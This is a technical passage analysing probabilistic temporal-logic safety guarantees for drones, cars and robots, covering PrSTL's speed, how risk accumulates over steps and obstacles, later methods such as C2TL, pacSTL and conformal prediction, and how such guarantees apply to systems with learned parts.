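Each optimisation took less than 2 seconds on Sadigh and Kapoor's computer, which had a 2.3 GHz Intel Core i7 processor and 16 GB of memory. But the drone is supposed to get a new plan every 0.03 seconds and the car every 0.1 seconds. A 2-second optimisation would be about 67 times too slow for the drone and 20 times too slow for the car.

The optimiser's computing time doesn't matter in a simulation, because the simulation can pause while the optimiser works. A real drone flying at 2 metres per second covers 6 centimetres in 0.03 seconds and 4 metres in 2 seconds. In the ceiling example, the snapshots span only 1.02 seconds of flight, so with a 2-second delay the correction that saved the drone would come too late.

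The 2-second figure is an upper limit for all three examples, and some steps may have been much faster. The ceiling rule belongs to Convex PrSTL and needs no yes-or-no choices, whereas the battery and crash rules both contain an "or". Sadigh and Kapoor don't give separate times, so the paper doesn't show whether any of the examples could have run in real time.

Better hardware and solvers have since made simple versions of this kind of control very fast. According to *On Real-Time Feasibility of High-Rate MPC using an Active-Set Method on Nano-Quadcopters* (2026), Linder showed in 2024 that a small microcontroller of the kind used on nano-quadcopters could run it 100 times per second. That work didn't involve temporal logic, which can still make planning slow. In *STL-GCS* (2026), planning a path for a simulated quadrotor under STL rules took 58.4 seconds. That planner computes the whole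 path in advance for a faster controller to follow, so its time isn't directly comparable with the 2 seconds for one step of PrSTL.

### Faster planning by sampling

Sadigh and Kapoor soon worked on the speed problem with Debadeepta Dey of Microsoft Research. In *Fast Safe Mission Plans for Autonomous Vehicles*, they acknowledge that general PrSTL problems quickly become too slow to solve as the number of constraints grows. Much of the difficulty comes from obstacles. To stay outside a triangular obstacle, a robot must be on the outer side of at least one of the triangle's three edges, so every triangle adds an "or" with three options at every time step.

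Their method, PrSTL-Tree, leaves these choices to random sampling. It builds on the rapidly-exploring random tree (RRT), a standard way to search for a path, and repeats the following steps:

1. It picks random points and discards any that lie inside a known obstacle or off the road.
2. It tries to connect each remaining point to the nearest part of a growing tree of paths. The PrSTL optimiser computes the connection, using only convex rules, and the method drops the point if no safe connection exists.
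3. It finds the point in the tree closest to the goal and the shortest path to it.
4. The robot follows this path for a few steps, updates its classifier with what it has sensed, and builds a new tree.

The optimiser solves a series of small convex problems instead of one large problem with many yes-or-no choices. Known obstacles don't have to be written in logic, because a short piece of code can check whether a point is allowed. This helps with irregular shapes, such as the boundary of a flying arena.

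Dey and colleagues tested the method on a simulated ground robot driving a quarter of the way round a circular road with triangular obstacles. For the original controller, they approximated the inner edge of the road by a polygon with 20 sides, which means another "or" with 20 options at every step. The times are for computing the whole trajectory:

| Obstacles | Original PrSTL controller | PrSTL-Tree | Speed-up |
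|---|---|---|---|
| All known in advance | 20.99 seconds | 1.42 seconds | about 15 times |
| Some detected on the way | 16.98 seconds | 2.13 seconds | about 8 times |

The original controller was faster when some obstacles were unknown, because the classifier represents an unknown obstacle by a single boundary line, which gives a convex constraint, while a known triangle needs an "or". PrSTL-Tree was slower when some obstacles were unknown, because its sampler handles known obstacles with little computation but its optimiser must handle unknown ones in every connection it computes. In *Towards Fast Safe Mission Planning*, a workshop abstract on the second case, Dey and colleagues mistakenly give PrSTL-Tree's time as 16.98 seconds before giving the correct 2.13 seconds.

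The speed-up is large enough to be convincing even from one example, and it makes sense given how many choices the sampler removes. But Dey and colleagues set ε to 0.5 for the unknown obstacles, which makes it easier to fit a straight boundary line to a triangle but leaves no safety margin. Although none of the trajectories they show hits an obstacle, the experiment therefore doesn't test the main idea of PrSTL, that a less certain robot should keep a greater distance. Without the margin, the constraint is also linear and easier to solve, so planning with ε = 0.05 might take longer than 2.13 seconds.

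## How later methods changed the guarantee

A PrSTL rule with ε = 0.05 limits the risk at each step, but the operator of a drone wants to know the risk of the whole flight. That depends on whether failures at different steps tend to happen together. For a plan with 20 steps, each safe with probability 95 per cent, the whole-run probability could be:

- *As low as 0 per cent*, if no two failures ever coincide. Boole's inequality states that the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. Here the sum is 20 × 5 = 100 per cent, so the inequality guarantees nothing.
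- *About 36 per cent*, if the steps are independent, because 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.
- *95 per cent*, if one fixed wall decides every step. The plan then fails only if its furthest point lies beyond the wall.

The drone's ceiling doesn't move, so the probability that a single plan stays safe in that example should be nearer to 95 than to 36 per cent. Replanning lowers it. Suppose a vehicle learns nothing on the way except that it hasn't hit the wall yet. After each move it rules out the shorter distances, calculates a new limit and drives up to it. Each move carries another 5 per cent risk, so the vehicle has only a 36 per cent probability of avoiding the wall for 20 moves, although the wall is fixed and every move obeys the rule. A vehicle with useful sensors does better, because successive estimates share most of their data and tend to be wrong together. But if it always drives up to its limit,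 its probability of staying safe for the whole run is still below 95 per cent.

An engineer who doesn't know how the failures are related can divide the permitted risk among the steps. By Boole's inequality, the total then stays within 5 per cent even with replanning, provided that the posterior is right and the optimiser always finds a plan. The table shows the cost for the wall at an estimated 2 metres with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres:

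| Number of shares | Risk per share | Margin in standard deviations | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.64 | 1.84 m |
| 20 | 0.25% | 2.81 | 1.72 m |
| 400 | 0.0125% | 3.66 | 1.63 m |
| 36,000 (an hour at ten steps per second) | 0.00014% | 4.69 | 1.53 m |

The margin grows slowly, but the last row depends on the tail of the normal distribution being accurate even for errors that happen about once in 700,000 cases.

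### One probability for a whole map

The risks from separate obstacles also add up. If a robot avoids each of ten obstacles around it with a probability of 95 per cent, Boole's inequality guarantees only a 50 per cent probability of avoiding them all. Jha and Raman's 2016 paper, *Automated Synthesis of Safe Autonomous Vehicle Control Under Perception Uncertainty*, dealt with this using Chance Constrained Temporal Logic (C2TL), which lets one probability cover a combination of inequalities. A rule can therefore require the vehicle to be outside every obstacle on the map with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

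"Always" and "eventually" remain outside the probability, so the rule still limits the risk only at each moment. Jha and Raman justify this by saying that perception gathers information about a particular instant. This isn't very convincing, because a robot that misjudges a wall now will probably misjudge it a tenth of a second later, and the risk over the whole run depends on how errors at different moments are related.

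C2TL computes a plan by dividing δ equally among all the sides of all the obstacles, which can make the plan more cautious than necessary. In the earlier example of a right turn, where one of four conditions had to hold with a permitted risk of 0.2, PrSTL required a gap of 1.07 units two seconds ahead, and a combined probability would have allowed about 0.95. C2TL's definition uses the combined probability, but the equal division leaves each condition a risk of only 0.05, which increases the gap to 1.72. The optimiser relies on one condition and switches off the other three, so three quarters of the permitted risk is unused. The 2018 article by Jha and colleagues adds a way of distributing the risk that finds plans with a lower objective value without raising the total risk.

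C2TL includes both logical negation and a probabilistic negation like PrSTL's. Jha and Raman give a theorem that the two are equivalent whenever δ is below 0.5, but the theorem is false. With δ = 0.1, a condition and its opposite can each have a probability of 0.5, which is below the required 0.9, so the logical negation is true and the probabilistic one is false.

The proof mistakenly treats the bound "less than δ" as equivalent to the weaker bound "less than 1 − δ". For δ below 0.5, the probabilistic negation implies the logical one, but not the reverse. Jha and Raman rely on the theorem to represent each constraint and its negation with a single 0/1 variable. Their rule for avoiding obstacles isn't affected, because it doesn't negate a chance constraint. But in a rule such as "if someone is on the crossing, drive slowly", an engineer who trusted the theorem could expect the cautious reading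 and get the one that lets the car go fast when there is an even chance that someone is on the crossing.

### One probability for a whole formula

A more direct solution is to require that the entire STL formula hold with a stated probability. *Shrinking Horizon Model Predictive Control with Signal Temporal Logic Constraints* (Farahani, Majumdar and colleagues, 2017) does this for linear systems with random disturbances. The uncertainty is in the system's motion, as when a gust of wind pushes it, rather than in a learned picture of the surroundings. The disturbances don't have to be normally distributed. If they are bounded, the method needs only their range and an interval containing their mean.

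Their controller plans to the end of the formula's time span. The end point stays fixed, so the horizon shrinks after each step, and what has already happened counts towards the formula. This avoids the optimistic assumptions in Sadigh and Kapoor's controller about the time beyond its horizon. With N steps, every new plan must satisfy the whole formula with probability at least 1 − δ/N. To turn this into constraints on single predicates, the method divides the risk again wherever the formula contains an "and" or an "always". For an "always" rule over 20 steps with δ = 0.05, each predicate in the first plan gets 1/400 of δ, as in the third row of the table.

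Farahani and colleagues prove that the controlled system satisfies the formula with a probability of at least 1 − δ if every optimisation has a solution. If a gust pushes a drone above 2 metres when the rule is "always below 2 metres", no later command can make the formula true, so the next optimisation has no solution. The theorem therefore excludes nearly all the runs in which the drone breaks the rule before the end. A probability for all runs would require a bound on how often the optimisation fails. However, if the drone carries out the first plan without replanning, the probability covers the whole formula, provided the model of the disturbances is right.

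They tested the method on a heating, ventilation and air-conditioning system, where it used significantly less energy than a worst-case controller. Brief failures are less serious in a building, because a room that gets too warm for a few minutes can be cooled again, and an infeasible step needn't cause a crash. When a step is infeasible, they suggest repeating the previous command and trying again.

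Dividing the risk fails in continuous time, because there are infinitely many moments and each would get a share of zero. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback Motion Planning for Stochastic Nonlinear Systems with Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, avoid the division. They plan a path as if there were no noise and add a controller that steers the robot back towards it. They calculate a tube around the path that contains the robot's real motion for the whole time with, say, 99.99 per cent probability. They then make the rule stricter by enlarging every obstacle and shrinking every goal by the width of the tube. If the noise-free path satisfies this stricter rule, the real robot satisfies the original one with at least the tube's probability.

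A four-legged robot completed its task in all 50 trials with this method. This is good evidence that the method works on hardware, but 50 trials are too few to establish a success rate like 99.99 per cent. They show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 6 per cent. Supporting 99.99 per cent would take roughly 30,000 trials without a failure, so that figure has to come from the proof, which assumes a known bound on the strength of the noise.

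In *Stochastic Robustness Interval for Motion Planning with Signal Temporal Logic*, Ilyes, Ho and Lahijanian (2022) calculate a range for a formula without assuming independence. If two conditions each have a probability of 0.95, the range for "and" is 0.90 to 0.95, which is correct however the conditions are related. For "always", though, they use the value at the worst single moment, so 20 steps at 0.95 still score 0.95. They call the result a measure of robustness. It is useful for ranking plans, but it is not the probability that the whole run is safe.

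### Two logics with one name

Yoo and Belta's logic, also called PrSTL, applies the probability to a whole formula, which may contain "always" and "eventually". *Control with Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic* calculates the probability of "always" as the product of the probabilities at each step, and the probability that "eventually" fails as the product of the probabilities that each step fails. These calculations are correct if the steps are independent. For a fixed wall they are too cautious, giving 36 per cent for a 20-step plan whose true probability is 95 per cent.

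For "eventually", the same assumption is too optimistic, which is worse. Their examples include a drone searching for people hiding in the mountains. Suppose a person is equally likely to be hiding in either of two valleys, and the drone plans to search the first valley four times. Multiplying the probabilities that each search fails gives a probability of 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 per cent, of finding the person. If the person stays put, the true probability can't exceed 50 per cent, because four searches of an empty valley find nobody. Replanning after each search would correct the estimate, but the drone would have chosen its first route using the wrong one.

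The two meanings of PrSTL have since become mixed up. Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *SENTIL*, credit the logic to Sadigh and Kapoor but define it with probabilities around whole formulas. One of their examples requires the probability of keeping a safe distance for the next ten seconds to be at least 0.99. Sadigh and Kapoor's logic can't express this, but it can require a probability of 0.99 at every moment of those ten seconds. As the arithmetic above shows, that may be a much weaker requirement.

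SENTIL is a monitor, a program that checks a running system but doesn't choose its commands. It fits a model of the sensor noise to past readings for which the true values are known. From each new reading it generates many possible signals, checks the formula on each, and counts how many satisfy it. It checks whole signals, so it doesn't need Boole's inequality or the assumption that steps are independent, but the noise model has to reproduce any dependence between errors at different times. Under the bound that Quansah and Bonnah use, estimating the probability that the formula holds to within one percentage point at 95 per cent confidence takes about 18,400 signals.

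In a simulated city drive, SENTIL's estimate of the probability of avoiding a collision for ten seconds fell to 0.94 at a crowded intersection because of uncertainty about where the pedestrians might walk. The car was still within 0.3 metres of its intended line, so a check of its position alone raised no alarm. SENTIL's alarm made the car slow down and leave more room, and the estimate was back above 0.99 within 1.8 seconds.

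The drone surveillance monitor by Yan and colleagues, also from 2026, uses PrSTL in Sadigh and Kapoor's sense. Its temporal operators distinguish a brief risk of intrusion from a lasting or repeated one. The guarantee covers the accuracy of the intrusion probability at each moment, and Yan and colleagues state explicitly that it doesn't cover whether the drone intrudes at some point on its trajectory. The result "PrSTL satisfied at 0.99" can therefore mean quite different things in two tools published in the same year.

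Putting probabilities on predicates is still common in logics other than STL. *Perception-Based Temporal Logic Planning in Uncertain Semantic Maps* (2020) does so in a form of linear temporal logic for teams of robots whose maps leave uncertain both where a landmark is and what it is, for example whether it is a person or a pole. A Gaussian boundary doesn't capture uncertainty about what an object is.

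### When the posterior is wrong

All of these calculations depend on the input probabilities being right, and they can be badly wrong. Yan and colleagues' monitor calculates a set of possible sensor errors that should contain the true error 99.5 per cent of the time. In simulations where the position estimate used only trusted readings, the set contained it 99.1 to 99.85 per cent of the time. When readings altered by an attacker were fed back into the estimate, the figure fell to 52.55 per cent in the hardest test, because the Gaussian distribution used in the formulas no longer described the errors.

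*pacSTL* derives its guarantee from recorded or simulated runs instead of an assumed distribution. The guarantee is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that new runs fall outside the prediction at a rate of at most ε, except with probability β that an unrepresentative sample makes this bound wrong.

In the main example, a simulated quadrotor with random starting states and disturbances flies for 5 seconds. It must never go above 1.5 metres, it must stay above 0.85 metres after the first second, and at every moment it must have either a low speed or a low rate of rotation. The method works as follows:

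1. It simulates 1,500 flights and, for each time point 0.25 seconds apart, fits an ellipsoid around the quadrotor's states. Together, the ellipsoids form a tube.
2. It simulates another 1,500 flights and counts how many leave the tube at any point. With β set to one in a billion, the count gives ε = 0.0912.
3. For every predicate and time point, it finds the lowest and highest robustness anywhere in the ellipsoid.
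4. It combines these ranges through the formula, taking minimums for "and" and "always" and maximums for "or" and "eventually".

The resulting robustness is between 0.035 and 0.1305. The whole range is positive, so the quadrotor obeys the complete rule with a probability of at least 90.9 per cent. This probability covers the whole run because the second step counts each flight once, however many time points it fails at. Adding up the risks of the separate ellipsoids would have given no useful bound, since the smallest is 5.33 per cent and 20 risks of that size already total more than 100 per cent.

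The bound is very cautious. In another 150,000 simulated flights, the robustness never left the predicted range. This is partly because the bound requires near certainty about the sample. With β at one in a billion, even 1,500 test flights without a miss would leave ε at about 1.4 per cent. Applying the same test directly to the robustness of each flight gave a better bound of 97.8 per cent, but took 6.6 seconds instead of 0.4. If the height limit changes, the engineer can also reuse the tube to check the new rule without simulating more flights.

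Conformal prediction is a related technique that is even simpler. Suppose an engineer records the largest amount by which the software overestimated the ceiling's height on each of 199 flights, and the 190th smallest of these errors is 0.25 metres. If the next flight is like the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 200, so it is at most 0.25 metres with a probability of at least 190/200, or 95 per cent. A drone that stays at least 0.25 metres below its estimated ceiling is therefore guaranteed to avoid the real ceiling for the whole flight with at least that probability, whatever the error distribution.

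The 95 per cent is an average over all the sets of 199 flights the engineer might have recorded, so a particular set can give a worse result. *pacSTL* gives this as its reason for not comparing itself with conformal methods, since a PAC guarantee covers the particular sample with confidence 1 − β. Both guarantees also average over flights, so a drone could have nearly all its failures in fog and still meet the 95 per cent if most of its flights were in clear weather.

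Neither technique helps if future flights differ from the sample. *pacSTL* assumes that the starting states and disturbances keep the same distribution, and its experiments don't include a change in distribution. This is a serious restriction for a controller like Sadigh and Kapoor's, because the controller can cause such a change. If the engineer adds the 0.25-metre margin, the drone flies lower, its sensors cover different parts of the ceiling, and the recorded errors may no longer apply. The quadrotor in the example had a fixed controller, so the problem didn't arise. *pacSTL* leaves several tasks for future research, including combining the method with controller design.

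### Guarantees for systems with learned parts

A broader proposal for AI safety depends on a model in the same way. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues describe a family of approaches, each with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

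PrSTL fits this scheme fairly well. Its world model consists of the equations of motion and the posterior over the ceiling or the other car. The specification is the formula with its values of ε. The optimiser's constraints act as the verifier, and a finished plan is easy to check by substituting the planned positions into the Gaussian inequality. But the proof covers only a single plan, not the robot's overall behaviour as it replans.

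The fit is weaker when learning is involved because, as Sadigh and Kapoor write, the safety properties are themselves a function of the sensor data and the classifier. A wrong posterior therefore changes the rule as well as the prediction, so the optimiser can correctly prove that the drone obeys the rule even when the rule allows it to hit the ceiling.

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) discusses why it is hard to write a better rule for perception. There is no mathematical definition of what a pedestrian looks like in a camera image, so nobody can state formally what a pedestrian detector should do for every image. It is easier to specify the behaviour of the whole system, such as keeping a car two metres away from people. PrSTL does this by having the engineer write a rule about free space and using labelled examples to show what counts as free.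 This makes the rule possible to write, but moves the difficulty of defining free space into the labelling.

Translating ordinary sentences into temporal logic is becoming easier. Tumova and colleagues report growing interest in using large language models for this, including work on guaranteeing that the translation is correct. Such tools help translate a rule like "stay two metres away from people", but they don't help decide what the sensors should count as a person.

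The best argument for such guarantees is that testing can't easily replace them. Engineers would have to repeat the 30,000 runs needed to support a figure of 99.99 per cent after every significant change to the robot. A proof also covers situations that nobody has tried. Its assumptions are listed, so engineers can monitor each one separately and, after an accident, find out which one failed.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the world model, and Tumova and colleagues acknowledge that the perfect models behind many formal methods don't exist in practice. The small drone is close to the best case because twelve numbers describe its state, the equations come from physics, and hitting the ceiling is easy to define. An AI system that writes software or advises people has no comparable equations and no short definition of harm, so the world model and the specification would be much harder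 to obtain than the proof. Even for the drone, an operator who sees "95 per cent safe" may not know that the figure applies to only one step and is valid only if the posterior is correct. Misreading the guarantee could make people less careful than if they had no number.
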